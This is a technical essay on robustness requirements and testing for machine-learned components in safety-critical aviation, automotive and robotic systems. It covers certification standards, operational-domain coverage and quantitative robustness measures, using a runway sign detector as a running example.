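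For each data type, the team prepared a pool of test values, some valid and some not. The integers included 0, 1, −1 and the largest integer the machine can store. The files included one open only for reading and one that the test had already deleted. Ballista then calls the function with every combination of values from the relevant pools, so a function with three parameters and ten values for each gets 1,000 calls. The pools include valid values because one handled error can hide another. On several operating systems, a request to write zero bytes returned normally whatever the other arguments were, so an invalid memory address caused a crash only when the length was valid and non-zero.

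Ballista grades the outcomes by severity on the CRASH scale, which Koopman, Sung and colleagues defined in *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks*. The last column of the table applies the scale to the No Entry sign detector from the earlier sections.

| Grade | Outcome of the call | Does Ballista find it? | Equivalent in a sign detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | The whole system crashes or hangs | Yes | The computer that runs the detector stops |
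| Restart | The program hangs | Yes | The detector stops producing results |
| Abort | The program terminates abnormally | Yes | The detector shuts down on a damaged frame |
| Silent | The program reports no error when it should have | No | The detector reports "no sign" for an image it cannot interpret |
| Hindering | The program reports the wrong error | No | The detector reports a camera fault when the problem is fog |

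Kropp and colleagues tested 233 operating system functions on ten mature commercial systems, using 190 test values for 20 data types. Depending on the system, 42% to 63% of the functions had robustness problems, and 10% to 23% of tests failed, normalised across functions.

These tests required only that the function neither crash nor hang. A tester can apply this pass-or-fail requirement to any input, even one that the function's specification doesn't cover. But recognising a Silent failure requires knowing what the function should have returned, and Ballista does not have this information. This limitation matters much more for a perception component, because its dangerous failures are mostly Silent ones.

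### Robustness tests on robots

Twenty years later, some of the same researchers applied the method to robots. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) describes five years of tests on 17 robots, autonomy systems and robotics libraries, including humanoid robots, industrial arms and unmanned vehicles. The researchers found hundreds of bugs and analysed more than 150.

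Tests that make single function calls do not work well on a robot, because its software builds up a picture of the world over time and its parts exchange messages in a closed loop, in which each movement changes the next sensor reading. Replacing the sensor data with an invented stream breaks this loop. The team's tool, ASTAA, instead intercepts messages while the robot is running and changes one field at a time. A test case might set the speed field of every odometry message to an impossible number for two seconds and leave everything else unchanged. As in Ballista, the false values come from a dictionary organised by data type.

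To pass ASTAA's tests, a system must also satisfy safety invariants, which are rules that must hold whatever the input. For example, the robot must not move while its emergency stop is engaged. The team added these checks because a vehicle that exceeds its speed limit near people can do more harm than one whose software crashes and stops it. With them, the team found an unmanned ground vehicle that could break its speed limit and a mobile robot whose arm could hit its own base.

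Checking invariants catches some of the failures that Ballista missed. A tester can see that a vehicle is going too fast without knowing the correct speed command. NASA's software engineering handbook has a similarly broad standard, under which a system in robustness testing may operate correctly, operate safely or degrade gracefully. A pass-or-fail requirement can therefore cover more than handling invalid inputs such as bad dates.

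### What carries over to learned components

Much of this works for a learned component whose inputs are a few physical quantities. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* describes conventional tests of how the 14 flight parameters are scaled, using values inside each range, at its limits and beyond them. The developers also set a robustness requirement for the network itself: no layer may produce a number outside its specified limits when all inputs are within their ranges.

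The original network could not guarantee this, because its activation function had no upper limit. The developers replaced it with one that clips every value to between 0 and 1. They then applied interval bound propagation, a method that calculates, layer by layer, limits on the network's values that hold for every permitted input. This gives stronger evidence than any number of tests, since it covers all of those inputs. However, it rules out only overflow, so a network that gave the same weight for every helicopter would also pass.

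Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe a similar success in the United States. Collins Aerospace and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed on a way to show that a small neural network, which recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, complies with existing rules. The function is only advisory, at assurance level D, and the network replaces a slower conventional algorithm. Developers can presumably use that algorithm to compute the expected answer for any test input, whereas developers of a sign detector have no equivalent.

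### Why a range check cannot reject fog

An ordinary program can detect most invalid values by their type or range. A negative airspeed, for example, is wrong whatever the aircraft is doing. For a camera, the equivalent checks catch a missing frame, an image of the wrong size or a pixel value of 300 on a scale that ends at 255. These checks are worth having, and a developer can test them as DO-178C prescribes.

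A foggy image passes all of these checks. Fog reduces contrast and pulls the pixels toward a similar grey, but each pixel keeps a permitted value and the image stays the same size. Redman and colleagues list snow, smoke, changes of light and a scratched lens among the other conditions that could degrade a learned component's sensors, and most of these also produce valid arrays of pixels. The network then processes the image like any other and returns "sign" or "no sign", both valid outputs.

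Equivalence classes do not help much either, because in a neural network the code path does not reflect the meaning of the input. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a single test case can achieve 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all of its neurons to some degree. If a clear image and a foggy one follow the same path through the code, Cantone's rule puts them in the same class, and the tester could drop one of them. A programmer could write each activation function as a branch, so that different images follow different paths, but 1,000 such functions allow up to 2<sup>1000</sup> combinations, which is more classes than anyone could test.

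A developer can still write a requirement about fog, for example that the detector must mark an image as unusable when visibility is below 1,000 metres. A tester can then collect foggy images and check the response to each. But visibility estimates from images will sometimes be wrong, particularly near the limit. Few developers could promise the right response for every image, so most would have to require it for, say, 99% of them. The detector would still pass or fail, but one wrong response would no longer prove a defect.

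### Placing the checks around the model

Defenders of the conventional view can answer that the model need not reject fog by itself. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) credits Bloomfield and Rushby with the principle that a system's architecture should compensate for components that engineers can assure only weakly. Engineers might add a second component of a different design, or a strongly assured guard, a form of runtime monitor, that checks the first component during operation. The guard can be ordinary software with pass-or-fail requirements. Redman and colleagues also accept this solution if the guard can detect and intercept bad behaviour quickly enough.

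A pass-or-fail requirement works best when a simple measurement can stand in for the difficult condition. For example, airports report visibility in metres, so a guard could switch off the sign detector whenever the reported value falls below 1,000. Fog can then be treated like any other out-of-range value, and DO-178C's tests apply in full. The guard would still miss a patch of fog at the far end of the taxiway, or flickering sign lamps, which no instrument measures.

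A check on the output can catch an error only if the wrong answer is implausible. To protect the systems that receive its estimates from absurd values, the weight estimator's last step forces every estimate into the range between the helicopter's empty weight and its maximum take-off weight, so a range check on the final output can never reveal a bad estimate. For the sign detector, a useful check would need independent information, such as the aircraft's position on a map of the restricted areas.

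Where neither a measurement nor a second source is available, the guard has to evaluate the image itself, and developers will often train it from data as well. Engineers then have the same difficulty specifying the right response for the guard as they had for the model. The reply is a sound argument about system design and preserves pass-or-fail requirements for the parts that engineers can specify, but it does not show that such parts can catch every abnormal condition.

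### ED-324/ARP6983

Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, has been working on a standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, that would connect learned components to DO-178C and related standards. The committee described the standard's scope to the FAA in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August presentation based on the seventh draft.

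The first issue covers aircraft, crewed or not, and ground systems for air traffic. It applies only to models that are trained on labelled examples and then frozen before they enter service. For aircraft, it goes no higher than assurance level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, which a sign detector for fully autonomous taxiing might need. The first issue also excludes information security and human factors.

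The helicopter team plans to train a separate model, without labels, to recognise inputs unlike the training data. The draft standard doesn't cover learning without labels, so it would apply to the weight estimator but not to the model meant to protect it.

The standard has not come out yet. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot, planned a second ballot for March 2026, and aimed to publish in June. In October 2026, *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* still described the standard as a draft. EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, also lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The group next meets on 7 December, 24 days before that target. EUROCAE expects supporting documents, including worked use cases, by mid-2027. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA was already concerned that the standard might arrive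 too late to support its own AI rules.

#### Correct, but with accepted errors

Two statements in the August 2025 presentation seem to conflict. One is that a deployed model is software and is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". The other is that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

They are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets its requirements and those requirements are statistical. The weight estimator's average error had to stay below 3% of the maximum take-off weight. It was 1.9% on 2,110 test samples, so the estimator passed.

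The word "deployed" can also be read to mean that correctness concerns the conversion of the trained model into aircraft software. The helicopter team required the two versions to give bit-for-bit identical outputs. Eight of nine combinations of processor, compiler settings and number format achieved this on the test data, and the ninth failed because its processor instructions rounded differently. This is a traditional pass-or-fail requirement, in which a single mismatch is a defect. The team measured the error on the trained model and relied on the exact match to apply the result to the aircraft software.

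There is no contradiction, but "correct" now guarantees less than it used to. Suppose the sign detector must find 95% of signs and finds 96%. It is correct and qualified, yet it misses one sign in 25. If the safety assessment treats it like other software, with no failure rate, the analysis omits those misses. The assessment has to include the accepted error rate as well as the pass-or-fail result. The draft leaves room for this, since it derives the performance requirements from the system level, but an analyst used to DO-178C could easily leave the error rate out.

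Known weaknesses are also harder to classify. The draft lets a model qualify with open problem reports, which ordinarily record defects still unfixed at approval. If testers find that the detector misses nearly every backlit sign, they could file a report or count those misses within the accepted 5%, and the presentation does not specify which is right. A report seems better because the misses share a cause and will recur whenever the aircraft taxis toward a low sun.

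Bezzecchi and colleagues report a related concern from the FAA, that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The agency expects applicants to set requirements for quantities such as the expected error, the statistical confidence in it and the output's sensitivity to small changes in input, and to show that the deployed system meets them.

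## Lack of robustness as a gap in the specification

When a robustness test reveals a missing check, such as the one for negative airspeed, engineers usually write the missing requirement and a few lines of code to satisfy it. Pai points out that DO-178C treats a lack of robustness as an inadequacy in the requirements, and argues that engineers should do the same for learned components. On this view, if a sign detector fails in low sun or behind a dirty lens, its developers defined the ODD inadequately or misjudged how often such inputs occur. The fix is to add those inputs to the specification and require correct output for them.

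### Abnormal inputs as part of the generalisation error

Machine learning research usually studies robustness separately from generalisation. Pai proposes one measure for both, the generalisation error *R<sub>p</sub>*(*f*) of a model *f*. For a classifier, if each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer as 0, this error is the probability of a wrong answer:

*R<sub>p</sub>*(*f*) = ∑<sub>*x*</sub> **1**<sub>*f*</sub>(*x*) · Pr(*x*)

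Pr(*x*) is the probability that input *x* occurs in service, and **1**<sub>*f*</sub>(*x*) is 1 if the model gets *x* wrong and 0 otherwise. If the developers include abnormal and limiting inputs among the *x*, the sum already contains the failures that people attribute to a lack of robustness. Pai therefore splits it in two:

*R<sub>p</sub>*(*f*) = *R<sub>p</sub>*<sup>(r)</sup>(*f*) + *R<sub>p</sub>*<sup>(g)</sup>(*f*)

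Term (r) is the share of the error that comes from a lack of robustness, which might be the relative frequency of abnormal inputs that lead to failures. Term (g) is the remainder, which comes from ordinary inputs that were new to the model. The total has to stay below a limit that Pai derives from the aircraft's safety objectives.

Suppose that 2% of the images with a No Entry sign are abnormal, and that the detector misses half of these and 5% of the ordinary ones. Then the (r) term is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, the (g) term is 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049, and the detector misses 5.9% of all such images. Developers can estimate both terms by counting errors on test images, so they need no separate theory of robustness. But Pai leaves this to future work. His example assumes a healthy camera and clean data, so he does not calculate the (r) term.

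The sum weights each failure by its frequency, so, like any required average, it can hide a rare but serious weakness such as the missed backlit signs. Splitting the error makes this weakness easier to see, but only a separate limit on the (r) term would rule it out.

The probabilities are also hard to obtain. Few developers know how often a cracked lens and a low sun occur together. Pai considers a careful description of Pr(*x*) a key part of defining the ODD and warns that the distribution can drift over time. Burton (2022) argues in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that nobody can describe this distribution perfectly for a system as complex as an automated car. If so, any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in service.

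Finally, developers have to decide which inputs count as abnormal. If they reclassify drizzle as ordinary, some errors move from the (r) term to the (g) term and the total stays the same. Pai's argument still holds, since safety depends on the total, but two suppliers who classify inputs differently cannot compare their (r) terms.

### From conditions to requirements and data

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, offer a way to find the conditions that belong in the specification. AMLAS is a process from the University of York for building a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use. It always calls for robustness requirements as well as performance requirements. To write the robustness requirements, developers identify the ways inputs can vary, such as differences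 in patients' ethnicity, the effect of weather on what a sensor records, and the ways each technology can fail.

A performance requirement for a component that detects pedestrians at a crossing might be to identify the people in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Robustness requirements then extend this requirement to a defined range of lighting and to people in any pose. The data must also cover each of these dimensions. If a vehicle has to work at all hours, its developers might have to collect images in sunlight, under cloud, on rural roads lit by headlights and under street lamps.

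A programmer can satisfy a new requirement by writing code, as in the airspeed example, but a model changes only when developers retrain it on suitable examples. They must then test whether it learned what they intended.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, gives the example of a component that has to find stop signs with a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position. The robustness requirement is to reach the same 0.90 across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. In this example, robustness is the performance requirement repeated under listed conditions, which is consistent with Pai's view.

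The levels give 1,728 combinations, and Hawkins requires data for every viable one. The example data set contains about 52,000 images of 43 classes of traffic sign. If every combination were viable, one image of each class in each combination would require 74,304 images. Even heavy rain, a single level, appeared in too few images, so the developers had to add synthetic ones.

In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) start instead from a list of known weaknesses of AI, which they call AI safety concerns. Developers have to show that each relevant concern is absent or under control. In the case study, a component of a driverless regional train marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the track.

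One of the concerns is a lack of robustness. The team excluded deliberate attacks because the train's risk analysis rated them as negligibly likely. From the ODD it then derived the natural conditions that the detector has to withstand:

- sensor noise
- adverse lighting
- adverse weather
- dust, droplets or defects on the lens
- partial occlusion
- geometrical transformations of the image

For each condition *i*, the developers build a data set *D<sub>i</sub>*, for example by changing the brightness and contrast of real images, and require that

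*PI*(*D<sub>i</sub>*) ≥ *v<sub>i</sub>* for every *i*

*PI* is a performance score, here based on how well the predicted track overlaps the true one. The threshold *v<sub>i</sub>* reflects how likely and how severe the condition is. These separate thresholds fix the weakness in Pai's sum, because a detector that misses the track in fog fails the fog requirement, however rare fog is. A team of safety, AI and railway experts chooses the thresholds.

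Schnitzer and colleagues concede that it is hard to show that such a list is complete. They therefore add a search, which they call counterfactual analysis, for unknown conditions that degrade performance, and set a threshold for the examples it produces. This is a sensible addition, but the search may find nothing only because it covered the wrong cases.

### An unforeseen animal on the road

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the automotive specification for AI. It includes a causal model of why an AI system performs inadequately, which, according to the introduction, is used to derive safety requirements and measures that reduce risk. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example in which the training data contain no animals because of an insufficient specification. When an animal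 appears on the road, the AI model misses or misclassifies it, and the car may hit it. The animal is the "triggering condition" that reveals the existing specification insufficiency.

Burton describes a similar chain in more detail. Limited training data, or ignorance of the conditions the system will meet, leaves an insufficiency in the model. Some inputs then trigger an erroneous output, which leads to a safety failure only if later processing does not catch it. Developers can therefore intervene at several points, for example by adding animals to the data or by adding a check that suppresses the model's output when the input is unfamiliar.

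The ISO/PAS 8800 model is more cautious than Pai's claim because it also includes performance limitations. Suppose that the specification lists deer, the training data contain thousands of them, and the perception component still misses a deer at dusk. The natural conclusion is that the requirements were adequate and the component did not meet them. Pai could reply that the developers gave too little weight to dusk in the input distribution. But one can say this after any failure by describing the missed input more finely, first as an animal, then as an animal at dusk, then as one behind a crash barrier at dusk, so the reply does not help developers decide what to add to the specification. Applying the two-part model involves checking whether the specification and the data covered the input before the failure, which developers can at least do.

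Widening the specification is only one way to close a gap. Hawkins explains that under ISO/PAS 8800, developers must tell the vehicle's designers about any requirement that the AI system meets in only part of its input space. The designers can then add a safeguard elsewhere. They can also narrow the conditions of use, which Burton expects to be necessary for many applications. If the specification excludes heavy fog, a missed detection in heavy fog no longer breaches it, but this protects people only if the vehicle stays out of heavy fog.

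A specification can also lack a target. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance requirements for the AI component. According to the paper, this assumption does not hold for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under limited conditions and a person must be ready to take over. The stop-sign example starts from such a target, a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, and derives a requirement to detect signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames. Without that permitted number, developers could list every relevant condition and still not know how many misses to accept in each.

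### How much of an ODD can tests cover?

To show that an ODD is complete, developers would need to show that it lists every parameter that matters and that their tests cover the combinations of those parameters. Only the coverage of combinations can be expressed as a number, and *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate it. EASA expects test data to cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but its guidance does not specify how to demonstrate that level.

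To apply the method, engineers first group related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. They then work out which parameters depend on one another, and use these relations to remove combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety. Next they divide the range of each parameter into bins. Finally, they check whether each remaining combination of bins contains at least one test, and turn the empty ones into new test scenarios.

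The team demonstrated this on VerticalCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and advises them how to change their vertical speed.

| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins after simplification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altitude of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
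| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine possible values | 9 | 1 |
| **Combinations** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

Two rules then removed more combinations. The first rests on the fact that two aircraft far apart in altitude cannot meet if little time remains. With a collision threshold of 100 feet and a closing speed of at most 3,200 feet per minute, the largest altitude difference that matters at time *τ* before the closest approach is

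*h*<sub>max</sub>(*τ*) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 3,200 ft/min × *τ*)

With ten seconds left, this is about 633 feet, so the rule removes every larger difference. With more than about 26 seconds left, it removes nothing. The second rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Together the rules left 76,416 combinations, about 60% fewer than before.

Stefani and colleagues then checked 1.97 million rows of simulation data from their earlier projects. These covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 relevant ones (2.62%). The earlier projects had not aimed for coverage, so the low figures are unsurprising. Still, the size of a data set is a poor guide to how much of an ODD it covers, since even this many rows left most of the relevant combinations untested.

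The reductions deserve scrutiny because engineers never test the combinations they remove. By far the largest reduction came from fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignoring the previous advice. The coverage figures therefore apply only when the other aircraft flies level. The second rule is also hard to defend, because it assumes that one's own aircraft continues in its present direction, while the first rule allows for changes in its vertical speed. If one's own aircraft is slightly below the other and descending gently, wrong advice to climb could cause a collision, yet the second rule excludes this encounter from the tests.

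Stefani and colleagues make clear that full coverage would not prove the model correct either. One test in a combination of bins shows only that someone has tested that region. Each altitude bin in the example is 30 feet high, and the model could give good advice at one point in a bin and bad advice at another.

#### Why coverage becomes harder with more parameters

VerticalCAS has only five variables. A component with ten parameters, each divided into ten ranges, has 10<sup>10</sup> combinations. A simulator that runs 1,000 tests per second would need almost four months to try each once. Two more parameters would raise this to about 32 years. For a camera-based component, the developers would also need a realistic image for each combination.

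Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests needed. In its simplest form, it covers every pair of ranges instead of every full combination. Ten parameters with ten ranges each have 4,500 such pairs, and each test covers 45 of them, so a few hundred tests can be enough. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that combined this technique with expert judgement to get a manageable set of scenarios, but notes that the earlier work did not measure how well those scenarios represent the ODD.

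Testing conditions in pairs can also miss failures that occur only when three are combined. The experts in the stop-sign example worried about such a case, and Hawkins reports that the developers added images of partly hidden signs in fog and low light.

Completeness and representativeness also pull in different directions. Coverage treats all combinations equally, whereas Pai's generalisation error weights them by frequency. A test set with one image for each combination would contain far too many rare cases to estimate that error directly. Developers could correct for this by measuring the error rate *e*(*c*) in each combination *c* and weighting it by the probability of that combination:

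*R<sub>p</sub>*(*f*) = ∑<sub>*c*</sub> Pr(*c*) · *e*(*c*)

This is mathematically sound, but it requires many tests in each combination instead of one. It also requires the probabilities, which developers are least likely to know.

### Conditions that nobody can list

Even complete coverage would include only the parameters on the list. The VerticalCAS list has no entry for a faulty altimeter, for example, so the tests could reach 100% without including one. This is the novelty problem that Kaakai and colleagues described, and critics of the specification view consider it fatal. Burton lists "ontological uncertainty", meaning insufficient knowledge about the input domain, among the causes of failure. Hawkins and colleagues warn of a "semantic gap" between what people want from a component and what they write down. They consider it very hard to formalise even a credible set of concrete requirements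 for an open environment, let alone a complete one.

Defenders can reply that a specification need not name every situation if it uses broad classes. Stefani and colleagues mention work by Schäfer and Cichon, who divide an ODD into small parts and represent objects as generic volumes instead of listing particular ones. Under such a requirement, a car might have to brake for anything above a certain size in its lane, including a deer, a sofa or a fallen crate, even if its developers had not thought of them.

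This is a good way to write a requirement, and it would probably have prevented the failure in UL Solutions' example. It helps less with the model itself, because developers who train a model to find "any object" still have to show it particular objects, and the model may learn those instead of the broad class. Their tests can also include only particular objects. Some hazards, such as ice or a hole in the road, are not volumes. A broad class of objects also does not help a No Entry sign detector, which has to recognise one particular thing among everything else at an airport.

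Another reply is to require a fallback, a safe action for every input that the rest of the specification does not cover. In the stop-sign example, software in front of the model can reject images that are too dark or noisy, or that show damage to the camera, and then put the vehicle into a safe state. A specification with such a clause is logically complete because it prescribes a response to every possible input, including those that nobody foresaw.

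The developers no longer have to list every abnormal situation, but the system now has to recognise one when it occurs. Darkness and noise are easy to measure, but the airport lamps described earlier, which flicker on camera, may produce images that pass every such check. The objection therefore still partly holds, because developers who write a requirement for situations they cannot list cannot test it on a representative sample of those situations.

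### What remains of robustness

Burton expresses a safety requirement as a contract, which makes it easier to see what widening the specification achieves:

for every input *i*: *A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

*A* is the set of assumptions about the input, *M*(*i*) is the output of the learned component, and *G* is the condition the output must satisfy. If the assumptions are false for some input, the contract holds whatever the component does. Widening the specification means relaxing *A* so that it is true for more inputs. With a catch-all fallback, *A* is true for every input, and *G* requires either a correct detection or a rejection. Robustness in Meyer's sense then no longer applies, because no input lies outside the specification.

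This result lets engineers classify the sign detector's failure to reject a misleading image as incorrect behaviour instead of a lack of robustness, but it does not make the failure less likely. The model's specification also usually remains narrower than the system's. Pai relies on pre-processing or the wider system architecture to ensure that the learned component receives only inputs from its defined input space, so someone still has to consider what the model does when that protection fails.

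A contract also does not distinguish between components that satisfy it. Suppose that two sign detectors meet their requirements down to a visibility of 1,000 metres, and that a guard should switch them off below that. Fog then reduces visibility to 900 metres before the guard receives a new visibility report. One detector still finds 90% of the signs, and the other finds 20%. Both passed the same tests, so an engineer needs to measure how performance changes beyond the specified limit to choose the better one.

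## Robustness as a measured degree

A sign detector's performance usually falls gradually as fog thickens. Every camera-based detector fails in thick enough fog, and almost all can cope with a trace of it. Whether a detector is robust to fog therefore depends on how much fog it must cope with and how many missed signs are acceptable, so the same detector can meet one standard and fail another.

Many researchers therefore treat robustness as a degree. *A Notion of Robustness for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rungger and Tabuada, 2013) defines it as the degree to which a system can function correctly despite disturbances, meaning unforeseen or erroneous inputs. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) gives a yes-or-no definition for learned models, but like Freiesleben and Grote's, it can be applied only after a range and a tolerance are set. Ben Braiek and Khomh expect the tolerance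 to be much smaller for a model that supports clinical decisions than for a spam filter.

An advocate of pass-or-fail requirements can accept all this, since a requirement is a threshold on a scale. The disagreement is about what engineers lose when they record only whether a component passed or failed. For the two detectors in fog at 900 metres, that record omits the difference between finding 90% and 20% of signs.

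### Severity, loss and probability

One component may count as more robust than another because it copes with more severe conditions, because it loses less performance in the same conditions, or because it is less likely to fail. These criteria can easily lead to different conclusions. Suppose a detector misses 2% of signs in drizzle, which falls one day in five, and 90% in dense fog, which occurs one day in a thousand. Fog is more severe and causes a greater loss of performance, but over the years drizzle accounts for more than four times as many missed signs.

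A claim that a detector is "99% robust to sensor noise" could mean that it keeps 99% of its usual performance in noise, that its output stays the same for 99% of images after a tester adds noise, or that the noise stays tolerable for 99% of the operating time. A supplier and a regulator could therefore accept the same figure but expect different behavior from the component.

Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) summarised 380 papers in *A.I. Robustness* and judged the notion of robustness "ill-defined". "Performance" needs a definition too, because they found that authors use the word for accuracy, precision, running time and sometimes robustness itself.

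### Small changes of input

The best-known measure concerns small disturbances. A component *f* is stable at an input *x* if, for every disturbed input *x*′,

‖*x*′ − *x*‖ < *δ* ⇒ ‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)‖ < *ε*

The double bars stand for the size of a difference. Any input closer than *δ* to the original must give an output closer than *ε* to the original output.

The formula appears in EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the two-year MLEAP research project. Following the ISO/IEC 24029 series, the report calls this condition "sensitivity" and keeps "stability" for the stricter case in which the output must not change at all. Stability suits a classifier that outputs "sign" or "no sign", while sensitivity suits an estimate such as a helicopter's weight. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project,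 and the conclusions are theirs rather than EASA's. Numalis sells a tool for proving such properties and edits the ISO/IEC 24029 series, so it has an interest in the methods the report recommends.

A small example shows how *δ* and *ε* are related. Suppose that a weight estimate never changes by more than 20 kilograms when the measured airspeed changes by one knot and everything else stays the same. Mathematicians call this 20 a Lipschitz constant, *L*:

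|*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ *L* · |*x*′ − *x*|

A sensor error of 3 knots can then shift the estimate by at most 60 kilograms. An error below *δ* = *ε*/*L* = 5 knots keeps the shift below *ε* = 100 kilograms. The same reasoning works for a classifier that produces scores. If the score for "sign" is 0.8 higher than the score for "no sign", and this gap changes by at most 4 for each unit of disturbance, no disturbance smaller than 0.8/4 = 0.2 can change the answer.

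For images, engineers also have to choose how to measure distance. Tocchetti and colleagues describe three common choices. *L*<sub>0</sub> counts the values that changed, *L*<sub>2</sub> is the straight-line distance, and *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the largest change to any single value. The table compares two changes to a grey image of one million pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Change to the image | *L*<sub>0</sub> | *L*<sub>2</sub> | *L*<sub>∞</sub> |
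| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dim every pixel by 10 levels | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Paint over a distant sign that fills 100 pixels, changing each by 100 levels | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |

Dimming is the larger change by *L*<sub>0</sub> and *L*<sub>2</sub>, and the smaller one by *L*<sub>∞</sub>.

No useful classifier can satisfy the strict condition at every input. As an aircraft approaches a sign, the sign goes from invisible to clear over a series of images, and one can add intermediate images until each is within *δ* of the one before. If no step that small could change the classifier's answer, the first and last images would get the same answer. A classifier that changes its answer along the way must therefore have inputs at which a disturbance that small changes the result. EASA's objective of verifying stability over the whole ODD cannot sensibly require the strict condition everywhere,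 so a developer has to show how common these sensitive inputs are and where they lie.

### How much disturbance a component withstands

An engineer can look for the largest *δ* that leaves the output acceptable, instead of fixing *δ* and checking the output. EASA's MLEAP project describes this as the open-ended form of the question and suggests it for comparing models that perform the same task in the same ODD.

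Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe a similar procedure for whole test sets, developed in the French research programme Confiance.ai. The requirement sets the largest permitted deviation from normal behaviour at a given intensity of disturbance. An engineer applies the disturbance to the test set and compares the model's results with those on the original data. If the deviation is within the limit, the model passes. If it is slightly too large, the engineer can lower the intensity until the deviation is within the limit, and if it is far too large, the engineer can stop. The engineer can also test at every intensity down to almost zero, regardless of the limit.

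Lowering the intensity of a disturbance until the model meets the requirement shows how much disturbance it can tolerate, but the model has still failed the original requirement. For example, a detector allowed to lose at most two percentage points at blur level 5 fails if it loses three, even if it loses only 1.8 at level 4. Testing at every intensity is more informative because it yields a curve of performance against intensity. The programme's tools use disturbances that represent physical causes, such as blur for camera vibration and missing rows of pixels for a damaged sensor. Awadid and Robert report trials on tasks that include weld inspection, but the results are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how well the procedure worked.

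MLEAP adds a check by an expert, who looks at example inputs from the point where the curve has fallen to an inadequate level and decides whether they could still occur in the ODD. A detector that fails only on images noisier than any working camera would produce may be good enough.

Suppose that two detectors find the following shares of signs:

| Visibility | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
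| Clear | 98% | 92% |
| 1,000 m | 96% | 91% |
| 500 m | 91% | 88% |
| 200 m | 40% | 70% |

If the permitted loss is five percentage points, B withstands fog down to 500 metres' visibility and A only down to 1,000. If the requirement is instead to find at least 90% of signs, A meets this requirement down to 500 metres and B only down to 1,000. Both results come from the same curves with different tolerances.

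### Performance lost relative to clean inputs

The simplest measure of loss is a ratio. Ben Braiek and Khomh define the robustness score of a model under a disturbance *φ* as its accuracy on disturbed data divided by its accuracy on clean data:

*R*<sub>*φ*</sub> = *A*<sub>*φ*</sub> / *A*<sub>clean</sub>

At 200 metres, detector A scores 40/98 = 0.41 and detector B scores 70/92 = 0.76. Like the difference-based measure, the ratio favours a component with little performance to lose, so it is meaningful only alongside the accuracy.

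Other measures compare a model with a reference. The corruption error, which Ben Braiek and Khomh take from work by Hendrycks and Dietterich, compares a model's errors at five severities of a disturbance with those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. A relative version first subtracts each model's errors on clean images. For example, if fog of one severity raises AlexNet's error rate from 40% to 80%, a newer model that goes from 20% to 50% and another that goes from 10% to 50% both have a corruption error of 50/80 = 0.63. Their relative errors are 30/40 = 0.75 and 40/40 = 1, so the second model scores worse, although its error rate is the same in fog and lower on clean images.

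Effective robustness is meant to correct for this. Researchers measure many models on clean and altered data, then fit a curve that predicts accuracy on the altered data from accuracy on the clean data. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it exceeds the prediction. For example, if a model finds 74% of signs in rain and the curve predicts 70% from its clean accuracy, its effective robustness is four percentage points. The measure separates a model that resists rain unusually well from one that is simply more accurate, but the result depends on which other models the researchers included.

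### The probability that a property holds

Statistical verification estimates the probability that a random disturbance makes a component violate a specified condition, whereas a worst-case measure treats one bad input the same as a million. For example, a tester might add random noise to one image 1,000 times and count how often the component's answer changes. If it never changes, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a change.

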